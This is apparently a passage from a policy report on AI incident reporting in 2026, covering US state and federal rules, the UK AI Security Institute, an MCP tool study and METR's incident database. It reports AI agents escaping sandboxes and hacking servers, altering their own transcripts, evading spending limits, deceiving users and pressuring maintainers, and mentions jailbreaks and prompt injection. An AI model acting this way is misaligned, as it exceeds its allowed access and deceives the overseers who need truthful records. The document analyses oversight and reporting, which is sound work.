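The comparison with aviation has limits. NASA cannot punish the pilots who report to it, whereas the state laws require companies to report to a government that can fine them. Pilots also have a personal interest in safety because they are on the aircraft. They usually notice when they have nearly hit something, whereas OpenAI took almost two months to find the Medicare breach. AI reports would share one weakness of NASA's reports. People choose what to send, so the number of reports does not show how often a hazard occurs, and a rise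 could mean either that there is more danger or that people are reporting more honestly.

### One national rule or separate state laws

The United States has no general duty for AI companies to report dangerous behaviour by their models. Existing rules cover only some of the consequences, according to Merken and Scarcella's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (2026). Public companies, for example, must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, and every state requires notice when a breach exposes certain personal data. A bill before Congress would require reports of attempts to evade human oversight.

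The federal government has tried to limit state AI laws. A budget bill included a ten-year moratorium on them, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove it. That December, IAPP reports, a White House executive order sought to weaken state AI laws through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, and New York and Illinois enacted their laws after the order.

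Congress could still override all three states' laws. A bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, would block state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models for three years after it passed. According to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), nobody had formally introduced the draft when California's legislature opened its new session on 7 December. That day, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced the ASSURE Act. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *RTFB* (2026) that it would bring SB 53 "closer to what it should have been in the first place". The federal draft could conflict with some of California's new proposals.

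Supporters of a single national rule argue that AI incidents cross state borders and that the federal government has more expertise in cyberattacks and national security. Representative Ro Khanna, who opposed SB 1047, still thinks the federal government is the better regulator. Companies also complain that laws vary from state to state. For incident reports, this variation is not very complicated, because the three states use the same definition and differ mainly in deadlines and recipients. It would become complicated if each state wrote its own definition of a near miss.

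State governments reply that Congress has not acted. When Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, he said that Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but had been unwilling, according to the Daily Herald. State laws also apply to developers based elsewhere if people in those states use their models.

The state laws contain a reasonable compromise, since each lets a developer follow a federal reporting rule instead once the state has accepted that rule as at least substantially equivalent. Illinois also requires the federal rule to include comparable audits. Congress could therefore give companies one national system without overriding the state laws, by passing a rule strong enough for all three states to accept. If Congress overrode the state laws without creating a federal reporting duty, it would remove the only American reporting rules written for frontier AI.

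Copying SB 53 into federal law would not solve the problem either. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) criticizes the law for having no systematic way to verify companies' compliance, and quotes Newsom as saying that it "does a little, not enough". If Congress adopted California's definition and barred states from going further, the Hugging Face breach would fall below the threshold nationwide, and New York could no longer require more.

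## The White House accord and federal incident practices

The US federal government has no equivalent of the state laws or the EU's AI Act. Congress is deadlocked over AI legislation, which President Donald Trump opposes. In autumn 2026, his administration instead collected promises from companies and gave them advice. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised this preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

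On 29 September, Trump ordered federal agencies to adopt "super intelligence" as the administration's official name for AI. The term usually means AI far more capable than people, but the administration uses it for AI broadly, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *AISN #83*.

### What six companies promised

On the same day, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also known as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which belongs to SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. Trump published the accord on his social network, Truth Social. It is two pages long, including a page of signatures.

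Companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of controls and audits, which Mascellino (2026) summarises in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

1. *Internal controls* monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. They should also ensure that models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
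2. *An internal team* checks that the controls, monitoring and detection work, and that staff fix the problems it finds.
3. *An independent outside auditor or evaluator* assesses whether the controls work.
4. *An independent committee of the board* receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and ensures that the company fixes the problems.

Under this arrangement, people who did not build the safeguards also judge them. At OpenAI, an internal team required to follow up every warning might have connected what colleagues saw in May with the June alert. A board committee meets too rarely to stop an attack, but it could hear warnings that managers would rather ignore. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, as Basu (2026) notes in *Trump's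 AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

The accord originally had no deadlines. The White House published some on 3 December, after the companies met with its AI task force, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should "aim" to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

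### Who checks compliance

The government does not check compliance with the accord. Each company writes its own standards and hires its own auditor, and its own directors review the results. In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026), published a week after the signing, former Federal Communications Commission chairman Tom Wheeler objects that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their oversight.

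Scope matters because an auditor could truthfully report that a company's controls work even if the company has chosen weak ones. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), published eight months before the accord, recommends that auditors examine the whole organisation, including its internal use of models, information security and how it makes safety decisions. It also proposes standard "assurance levels" to show what a given audit can and cannot establish. It adds that audits will be credible only if someone oversees the auditors and there are many more of them. The six companies had only four weeks to hire auditors after the White House announced the deadline. The audits Illinois will require from 2028 have stricter rules on auditor independence.

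A company that breaks the accord faces no stated penalty. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it. Trump also told reporters that it was "very hard" for outsiders to get into such complex models, even though the agreement relies on outside auditors. He named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that would deal with bad actors, but did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, which can sue companies for deceiving consumers.

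Breaking a commitment under the accord could still have legal consequences under state law. California requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so the state's attorney general could enforce the accord's controls if a company wrote them into its framework. The risk of enforcement also gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep the controls out.

Two signatories, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, called the accord a start, whereas Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as mission accomplished. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the accord as in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation but thinks it leaves other questions unanswered.

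### The Super Intelligence Force

In early October, Trump unveiled the Super Intelligence Force, the task force that later negotiated the accord's deadlines. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. After Anthropic disclosed that its agents had filed visa applications on a live government website, the Force announced that developers must immediately report incidents with their models and quickly remedy any harm, according to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026).

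No general federal law makes the word "must" binding. The Force can embarrass a company that stays silent, and the government can buy AI from other companies, but neither creates a legal duty.

Disclosing incidents "immediately" is also less demanding than it sounds, because a company can disclose only what it has noticed. Anthropic took more than two months to discover that its model had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip. An immediate report is likely to be incomplete, as OpenAI's first email to Services Australia was. A short alert followed by mandatory corrections would therefore work better than one report that must be both immediate and complete.

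At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the Force asked Emil Michael, one of its vice chairs and the under secretary of war for research and engineering, to design a process for companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials. The process will need categories, because the Force is also interested in jailbreaks, in which a user tricks a model into ignoring its safety rules. Users attempt jailbreaks all the time, and if companies reported every attempt, officials could easily overlook a report of an escaped agent.

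### Ten practices in five stages

The day after that meeting, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision.

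| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Build technical controls<br>2. Get staff and the organisation ready to respond |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity<br>4. Test and secure the monitors |
| Respond | 5. Collect, keep and analyse evidence<br>6. Limit and shut down unwanted activity |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before agents resume |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties<br>9. Notify the government<br>10. Share information publicly |

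Most of the technical controls are established security measures. Agents should have only the access they need, reach the internet through a monitored gateway and communicate only through intended channels. Companies should expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses frequently. Following this advice would have made the July attack harder, but much of it was already standard by then and OpenAI had not followed it.

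Companies should also run drills, set criteria for scoring incident severity and give outsiders a way to report problems. A reporting channel would help a website owner who knows whose agent is responsible, but Hugging Face did not know. The agencies list severity scores as an area for future work. Until there is a common scale, two companies could score the same event differently, and officials would have trouble comparing their reports.

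### Evidence and reporting

After an incident, a company should preserve the evidence, reconstruct what its agents did and analyse the root cause. Its logs should be tamper-resistant. Hoefer emphasises that this involves much more than emailing the federal government. The falsified transcripts and the missing first message board in OpenAI's case show why these measures are needed.

Two of the recommendations conflict unless a company plans ahead. To prevent unauthorised coordination, the agencies recommend single-use infrastructure, computers that the company discards after one task. Any evidence stored only on such a computer disappears with it. Responders also can't delay shutting down an attack until they have collected all the evidence. The company therefore has to send logs to separate storage from the start.

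The recovery stage addresses what was probably OpenAI's most damaging mistake in July, resuming its hacking tests too soon. To verify containment, OpenAI would have had to try to break out of the rebuilt sandbox before letting the agents back in. This might have missed flaws that even the software's maker didn't know about, but it would have forced someone to ask how the agents had got out and what they had been doing.

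The agencies treat reporting as three separate tasks because affected parties, the government and the public need different information. The owner of a compromised server needs to know which files an agent read and which passwords to change. Officials need enough technical detail to compare the incident with others, while the public version can leave out unfixed weaknesses. Companies can share information about incidents and near misses with NIST, the NSA and CISA. Reporting would be simpler for companies if Michael's process used the same form.

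Hoefer expects a growing collection of reports to show which controls fail repeatedly, which safeguards catch the failures and which alarming test results rarely lead to harm. Standards bodies and insurers could also use this evidence. But if only careful companies send reports, they will appear to have the most incidents. Officials should not rank companies by the number of reports unless they have another way to tell how many incidents went unreported.

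### Control incidents and cybersecurity incidents

The agencies define a control incident as an event in which one or more agents take significant actions that nobody instructed them to take and that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. Only those that define the task or ensure human oversight count. They can be implicit, so an agent can cause a control incident without breaking a written rule. The definition covers events during development, testing and use, whether or not they affect outsiders.

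A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but posed "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so". For example, a tester might discover that a sandbox full of hacking agents has had an open internet connection for a week, but that no agent has used it. Other companies would want to know about this even though no agent misbehaved.

In a control incident, the AI system is the source of the problem. In a cybersecurity incident, a computer system or information is the target. The Hugging Face break-in was both, because uninstructed agents attacked another company's servers. Other events are harder to classify:

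| Event | Control incident? | Cybersecurity incident? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's agents file real visa applications after a practice form fails to load | Yes, if the filings were "significant" | Probably not |
| Hidden instructions on a web page make an agent send customer records to an attacker | No, unless the agent also does something uninstructed | Yes |
| A purchasing agent splits a bill into smaller payments to get around its spending limit | Yes | Usually not |

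Hoefer thinks the visa applications look a lot like a control incident. The main doubt is whether they were significant, since the State Department processed none of them, but entering a live government process seems significant enough. The department said its systems were never compromised, so this was not an ordinary intrusion. It may still meet NIST's existing definition of a cybersecurity incident, which includes violations of acceptable-use policies, because filing unauthorised applications might violate a government website's policy.

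The prompt injection does not count as "uninstructed," which means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. An operator may need days to find the hidden instructions, so a reporting form should allow "cause unknown." During the Hugging Face attack, agents sent messages persuading each other to continue, and a company might argue that each was following another's instructions. This argument should fail because the definition expressly covers incidents involving several agents, but the agencies could rule it out explicitly in the next version.

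The agencies give unauthorised financial transactions as one example of a control incident outside cybersecurity. The purchasing agent got around a limit without breaking into anything. If it had paid the wrong supplier while staying within its limits, the error would have been a reliability failure.

In its own press release, NSA (2026) describes control incidents as significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. An agent that disabled its monitoring inside a sealed laboratory would fit the joint definition but might not fit this one. The joint definition is better because a company that waits for an impact outside the laboratory misses its earliest warning.

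### Whether the practices neglect victims

Another criticism, made by Parnes (2026) in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, is that the practices leave victims of break-ins by agents dangerously exposed. He co-founded Mitiga, which sells cloud breach detection and response services, so he stands to gain if potential victims spend more on defence.

His complaint is only partly fair, since coordinating with affected parties is one of the ten practices. But the agencies wrote the practices mainly for organisations that train, test or deploy agents. If an agent enters a hospital's server, the hospital cannot insist on a warning, because the agencies have only advised the company responsible to give one. The agencies could help by publishing a companion guide for victims on how to recognise an attack by an AI agent, preserve the evidence and find out which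 developer to call.

### Candid reports and safe harbours

A candid report explains what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew at the time. As Hoefer points out, this information helps others prevent the next incident, but plaintiffs, regulators and prosecutors can also use it to build a case. OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face breach. According to Duball, the suit alleges a violation of California's computer-access law and contends that the agents' autonomy is not a sufficient defence. The plaintiffs' lawyers would surely want any internal analysis of why staff let the tests continue after the June alert.

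A safe harbour is a legal protection for those who meet certain conditions, such as reporting promptly. GovAI has recommended piloting legal protection for early and candid reports. There are several ways to do this, and existing US law has models for two of them:

- *Keep the report out of court.* A 2022 federal law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure bars courts from admitting a company's mandatory report as evidence, along with documents that it created solely to prepare the report. Plaintiffs can still use the underlying logs and emails.
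- *Waive penalties.* The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the fine or suspension if a pilot reports a violation to NASA within ten days. The violation must have been inadvertent and must not have involved a crime or an accident, and the pilot must have a clean recent record.
- *Block lawsuits.* A legislature could bar claims for damages over any incident that a company promptly reports.

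Keeping the report out of court does the least harm, though it deprives plaintiffs of a convenient summary, which matters most to those who cannot afford experts to search millions of log entries. Waiving penalties does more harm, because a careless company could escape punishment by filing a report. Blocking lawsuits would be worst for victims, who would bear their own losses so that the rest of the industry could learn from what happened. It would also remove one of the few financial reasons that American companies now have to be careful.

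A sensible start would be to protect only the report, and only if the company files it promptly, corrects its errors and tells the people affected. Companies that conceal evidence should not be protected. The administration cannot provide all of this protection by itself. Federal agencies can agree not to use a report in their own cases, but keeping it out of private lawsuits takes legislation.

A safe harbour also has to be more generous if reporting is voluntary, because a company that can stay silent without penalty will report only if the protection is worth more to it than staying silent. If the law already requires a report, a narrow protection may be enough to make the report frank.

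### Voluntary or binding rules

Speed is the best argument for the voluntary approach. The accord was signed 70 days after OpenAI publicly linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in, and the ten practices followed 17 days later. Australia, by contrast, does not plan to introduce its legislation until 2027. The practices should also be quick to revise. The agencies labelled their document version 1.0 and expect new technical solutions to change the details.

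Voluntary rules can also be broader, because companies have less reason to fight a definition that does not bind them. The federal practices cover near misses and harmless escapes during testing, whereas California's lawmakers narrowed their definition to satisfy opponents. The federal government therefore has a better definition of the problem than the states do, but it cannot require anyone to use it.

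Competition makes that weakness worse. A company that pauses its tests to verify containment may fall behind a rival that carries on. According to emails described by The New York Times, OpenAI executives called for faster testing, which then went ahead without appropriate security checks. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argues that the risks will fall only with "robust legal liability", regulation and a change in the race between developers. OpenAI paused some of its training after July without a legal order, so he may be too pessimistic about voluntary measures. But the pause followed a public scandal, and many near misses never become public.

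Unlike laws, which have to be published, voluntary arrangements can also be secret. An executive order in June led to a voluntary framework under which the federal government reviews frontier AI systems. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump to publish the framework. There can be good reasons to withhold details of a model's hacking abilities, but they hardly justify hiding the rules of the review. Outsiders cannot tell whether a company has followed the rules if they are secret.

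The ten practices may still acquire some legal force. In a negligence case, a court can consider voluntary government guidance as evidence of what a careful company would have done. Federal agencies could also require AI suppliers to follow the practices under their contracts. Neither route would affect a developer that has no government contracts and whose incidents stay hidden.

The accord's signatories accept that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into laws or regulations. In June, OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal framework, which Khan (2026) examines provision by provision in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Congress could begin with the practices least likely to become outdated, by requiring companies to preserve logs, warn affected outsiders and report control incidents and serious near misses to one federal office. The best way to build a sandbox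 changes too quickly to put in a statute, so the three agencies could continue to revise their advice on it.

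## The UK AI Security Institute and the monitoring of agents in use

The United Kingdom has no general law on frontier AI, but its AI Security Institute is one of the largest and best-funded public bodies that test frontier models. Developers voluntarily let the institute examine their models before release. In 2026 the institute also published a study of the tools people give AI agents, an early attempt to find out what agents do after release.

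### Mandate, budget and access to models

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced what is now the AI Security Institute in November 2023 at an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. It tests leading systems before release, advises the UK and allied governments on emerging risks, and researches ways to make AI safer. It has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to publicly funded supercomputers. Apart from senior leaders, staff can earn at most £145,000, and many gave up multimillion-dollar pay packages at AI companies to work there, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

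The institute's red team poses as attackers and tries to make models give dangerous help. In spring 2026, the team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. The institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, and it reports these gaps to the companies so that they can fix them. It shares much of its research only with certain companies and government agencies, so outsiders cannot check all of its work.

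In at least one case, the institute got access to a model through goodwill before the EU did. In April, Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public over fears that it could exploit security flaws. The institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing, and it released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. EU institutions had to press Anthropic for access.

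Companies give the institute access to their models voluntarily and can withdraw it at any time. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) says that the institute's way of working has been under threat. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that the government had spent weeks working with the companies and the US government to "retain access" to models before release. By then the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to Narayan's *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026).

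Accounts differ on how much the institute learns about how companies train their models. The institute's website advertises "privileged access" to companies' development approaches, but The New York Times reported that its researchers receive no information about how top models are trained. Both could be roughly true if companies discuss their methods but don't share training records. Without those records, the institute can discover that a model breaks rules but will struggle to explain why. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack had the same difficulty.

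### Staff and money in Brussels and Washington

The institute's technical staff is more than twice the size of the roughly 40-person safety unit in the EU's AI Office, but the institute lacks the AI Office's legal powers.

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST. The New York Times put its 2026 funding at about $10 million, while IFP, a Washington think tank, puts its operating budget at $15 million. IFP estimates that CAISI would need at least $84 million a year to carry out the tasks in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, roughly the same as the UK institute's £66 million (about $88 million).

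In Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI says it would be good for the United States to be able to do what the UK institute does, since the leading companies are American. A draft bill from the House Science Committee (2026) would establish CAISI in law, which would make it harder for a later administration to close, but Congress would still have to fund it.

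### What British legislation would change

In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a committee of MPs, identified ten gaps in the UK's arrangements. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), its report, points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. The last of these gaps is probably the most serious, because a company can release a model despite the institute's warning. The committee also found that the government lacks powers to restrict or halt deployment, and that developers need not provide evidence of safety before release.

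The government is acting through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers essential services such as health, energy and drinking water. It tabled an amendment on AI incidents on 19 October, with secondary legislation and consultation to follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. A week earlier, the Cabinet Office had said in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that ministers would look at how to identify and report near misses.

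The new clause could reach well beyond Britain. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, writes that a developer could count as a critical supplier if, for example, an energy company used its model. The government could then inspect the developer, test its systems, make it run its own tests and impose sanctions if it refused. Smith objects that ministers introduced the clause too late for proper scrutiny, a fair complaint about such a broad power. Howse (2026) reports in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* that ministers have also explored powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks.

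The government remains wary of a general AI law. Business secretary Jonathan Reynolds told the BBC in December that such a law could cut Britain off from the newest models, according to Constantin's *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (2026). Smith cites GovAI research that allows a rough check of this claim. Developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. An AI law can't explain the UK figure, because Britain had none. The EU's higher figure suggests that regulation may delay or prevent some releases, but most models still arrived on time. Reynolds's worry is more convincing for a law that lets the government block releases than for one that requires companies to allow tests, since the main companies already allow tests without being required to.

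### The study of 177,000 agent tools

Tests before release cannot show what customers will later connect a model to. An agent can send an email or move money only if someone has given it a tool for that. The tools people download therefore give some idea of what agents can do. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) counted the ones that work through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard Anthropic released in November 2024. A developer writes a small program, called an MCP server, that offers one or more tools to any compatible agent.

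Stein, who works at the institute and the University of Oxford, searched the code-sharing site GitHub and the MCP directory Smithery for MCP servers. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, removed entries that were not MCP servers. This and other filters cut 73,338 candidates to 19,388 servers, which offered 177,436 tools. To estimate use, Stein collected monthly downloads from two public software registries, which had figures for 3,854 of the servers.

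Claude also sorted the tools by what they let an agent do:

- *Perception* tools read data, for example by searching for concert tickets.
- *Reasoning* tools analyse data or help the agent plan.
- *Action* tools change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file or sending cryptocurrency.

A separate label distinguished narrow tools, such as one that only transfers a particular currency, from general-purpose ones, such as one that controls a web browser. Human experts agreed with Claude about 80% of the time on the three types and 72% on generality.

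Only 36% of the published tools can act, while 51% read and 13% reason. But the action tools are far more popular, and their share of downloads more than doubled in 16 months:

| Measure | Early figure | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Action tools' share of downloads | 27% (November 2024) | 65% |
| The same share for tools from registered companies | 21% (November 2024) | 71% |
| General-purpose tools' share of downloads | 41% (November 2024) | 50% |
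| Public tools | About 4,900 (January 2025) | About 177,000 |
| Servers that can make payments | 47 (January 2025) | 1,578 |
| New servers with signs of AI co-authorship | 6% (January 2025) | 62% |

The AI Security Institute's *How are AI Agents used?*, a summary of the study, gives the starting share of action tools as 24% instead of 27%, which hardly affects the trend. Much of the growth came from tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer. Software development and other IT work accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads. Most action tools support medium-stakes work, such as administering computer systems, but finance has more high-stakes tools than the general pattern would predict.

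The Bank of England worked with the institute on the project because payments by agents could eventually affect financial stability. Public tools can give regulators early notice of features that AI companies later build into their products. For example, an unofficial tool for Google Calendar appeared in December 2024, four months before Anthropic built one into its product and eight months before OpenAI did.

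### What downloads cannot show

A download is an installation, and Stein could not observe whether an agent ever used the tool. The method also counts each installation once for every tool on the server. If a server has nine tools that act and one that reads, a single installation counts as nine action downloads, even if the agent only reads. The 65% therefore describes the tools people make available to agents, not the share of agents' activity that is action.

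The sample also leans towards programmers. People who turn on a ready-made connector in a chatbot do not download anything, and companies' private tools do not appear in public registries. On Smithery, which also counts the use of tools hosted elsewhere, IT tools made up about 80% of use rather than 90%. Half of the downloads of action tools came from the United States and only 5% from China, but one of the registries mostly serves Western users.

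General-purpose tools are the biggest problem for this method. A cryptocurrency tool has an obvious use, but an agent could use a browser to compare train times or to break into a website, and the download would look the same either way. Stein warns that counting tools will become less informative as general-purpose tools spread, and useless if agents start building their own tools as needed.

By August, the security company Island had examined 475,865 tools and found possible security concerns in 49% of the server versions it scanned (Mitchell, 2026, *Island flags security concerns in nearly half of MCP servers*). It had not confirmed that these concerns were real weaknesses. Island also used a different method from the earlier count, so its larger number does not measure growth since February.

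### Usage statistics from developers

Many people now use consumer agents. Meta released an agent system called Muse in September, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts (CNA, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, 2026). On 2 December OpenAI opened its agents, called Dots, to subscribers who pay $20 a month. Dots can browse, send email and make purchases through accounts users connect (Fortune, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, 2026).

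At this scale, even very rare failures happen often. If 10 million people each gave an agent ten tasks a day, and agents breached a limit in one task in ten million, there would be ten breaches a day. A tester would need about 30 million trials without a breach to show that the rate was below one in ten million. These users would run that many tasks in just over seven hours.

Companies like Meta and OpenAI hold the records of those tasks. They could publish how many payments their agents make, how often a safeguard blocks an action and how often users stop an agent partway. Some developers already publish statistics, but the studies that Stein compares variously measure conversations, queries or units of text, so their figures can't be added together. A regulator could require common definitions.

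People tell agents about their health, money and families, so a regulator should not receive the conversations. A developer can use software to sort them into categories and release only the totals, leaving out categories so small that they might identify someone. Competitors would learn something about the developer's business from the totals, but this is a modest drawback, and the regulator could keep the most sensitive figures confidential. The regulator would also need the right to audit a sample, because a developer might otherwise undercount its agents' failures.

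### Logs kept by operators

A company that uses agents can see what they did to its own files and accounts, which the model's developer often cannot. But it must first know that the agents exist. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) describes how to find agents that staff installed without permission. Configuration files list an agent's tools even when the agent is not running, and a working agent starts a recognisable chain of programs, from the tool servers to the browsers they control. The paper's detector reads configuration files only in the user's profile, so it misses tools set up inside a project folder.

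Locally installed tool servers run with the permissions of the user's account. An ordinary log may therefore show that an employee deleted a file even though the employee's agent did it. Operators need logs that record the agent's actions separately from the user's, along with the instruction the agent was following.

Such logs would let an investigator determine whether an agent had exceeded its limits, but they would also record a lot about the employees and customers whose data the agent handled. An operator could keep the contents for a few weeks and a list of actions for longer, and open the full record only after an incident. The log should stay with the operator, since a central government store of everyone's agent activity would be an obvious target for hackers.

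### Identifiers for agents

A website owner may see suspicious traffic without knowing that an agent is behind it, or whose agent it is. Stein mentions agent IDs, which other researchers have proposed because agents increasingly work in places built for people and are hard to tell apart from human users.

An agent ID could work like a vehicle's number plate. The company hosting the agent would attach a digitally signed code to the agent's requests. A website could verify the signature but would not learn the operator's name. If the agent caused harm, the website's owner would report the code to the host, which could look up the operator and stop the agent. If Services Australia had noticed the intrusion, it could have used such a code to contact OpenAI.

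A permanent code would let websites follow one person's agent around the internet, so hosts should change the codes regularly and keep the key that links them to users. Authorities would need a legal basis to ask a host for a user's name. The bigger weakness is that an agent can leave the code out if it has escaped its sandbox or its operator is a criminal. Websites could block all automated traffic without a code, but they might then ask human visitors to prove they are human, which would also reduce privacy. IDs would work best for ordinary mistakes by agents whose operators want to behave well.

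### Reports from users and staff

Users and bystanders sometimes notice what automated monitoring misses. Out-Law reports that during one of the institute's own tests, an agent invented online identities to pressure an open-source project into accepting malicious code, and a human maintainer caught it. A public reporting channel would let such people submit evidence. It would also attract complaints about ordinary errors, and users may attach private conversations, so the body running it would need staff to sort the reports and remove personal details.

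Employees of AI companies can reveal information that outsiders can't see, including warnings that managers ignored. The parliamentary committee lists weak protection for whistleblowers among the ten gaps it identifies. Companies have a legitimate interest in keeping model weights and security flaws secret, so a law could protect disclosures to a designated public body without protecting publication online. The institute has staff who could understand the reports. But it depends on the companies' goodwill and might hesitate to pursue them, so a regulator with its own powers would be a safer recipient.

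### METR's risk report and its 44 incidents

Independent researchers can combine evidence from several companies. Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR assessed agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines the risk of a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running autonomously without people's knowledge. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information about how they used these models.

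METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the main conclusion, that such agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. METR also judged that keeping one going against a determined effort to shut it down was well beyond the abilities it had observed.

Of the 44 incidents in METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, 24 come from public documents, 18 from METR's own tests, and two from companies that shared them anonymously. METR scored each incident for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task, and for deception. It found both in 25 incidents, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer inspection.

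The number is a poor measure of how common such behaviour is. METR found more than 100 cases of cheating in its tests and included only those it found most interesting. Of the 24 public incidents, 21 came from Anthropic's reports on its models and three from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic's agents may not behave worse than others, because a company that publishes more detail will have more incidents in the database. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report.

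No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence in any of the 44 cases, so METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught them all. That conclusion was reassuring in May, but less so after OpenAI's agents altered some of their own transcripts in July.

A database like this exposes fairly few company secrets, because METR can publish what an agent did without revealing how the company built it. But METR needs companies' consent to get the internal evidence, much as the UK institute does.

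### Agents that run on open-weight models

Developers can monitor agents that run on their own servers, but once someone has downloaded an open-weight model, its developer cannot see the instructions it receives or the actions it takes. Open-weight models are also not far behind closed ones. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on 3 December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed the best publicly available closed models by about three months.

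If that gap holds, a dangerous ability that the institute finds in a new closed model in December may appear in a downloadable model around March. That leaves some time to repair software, but much too little to pass a law. Testing models before release could give somewhat more notice.

Matias and Zhang consider a June demonstration more concerning than the Hugging Face attack. Researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads from device to device. The models run locally, so no AI company would see the worm in its logs.

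Other organisations would still hold some evidence. The websites that distribute weights can count downloads, and cloud companies know who rents the powerful computers that the largest models need. A business that builds an agent on an open model can keep logs, and victims can report attacks. Stein's method also partly covers these agents, because an MCP tool works with any compatible agent, whichever model the agent uses. Most of these methods would miss a small model running on a private computer. Looking for one would require searching people's devices, which would be disproportionate to most of the risks.

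For this reason, Matias and Zhang want incident reporting to cover the whole supply chain. They also object to rules, such as New York's RAISE Act, that apply only above a certain amount of training computation. Such rules miss a company that runs thousands of agents on a downloaded model without training any models itself. Matias and Zhang would instead select cases by how autonomously an agent works, where it works and which tools it has.

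These criteria could include many small businesses that hardly need a safety framework, such as a shop whose agent orders stock up to a fixed limit. If the agent got around the limit, though, a report of a few lines would be useful, particularly if other shops had the same problem. Matias and Zhang recommend infrastructure that makes reporting easier. A public body could provide a standard form, and software suppliers could fill in most of it automatically from the agent's log.

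## Emergency plans for AI that its operator cannot stop

Most of the agents that crossed boundaries in 2026 ran on computers that their operators could switch off. A government also needs a plan for an agent whose operator is missing, unwilling to act or locked out. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) urged the US government to prepare for AI emergencies, including loss of control, as it prepares for terrorism and pandemics, whose form and timing are also unpredictable. A year later, the research organisation RAND examined what such preparations would involve.

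### RAND's assessment of emergency planning

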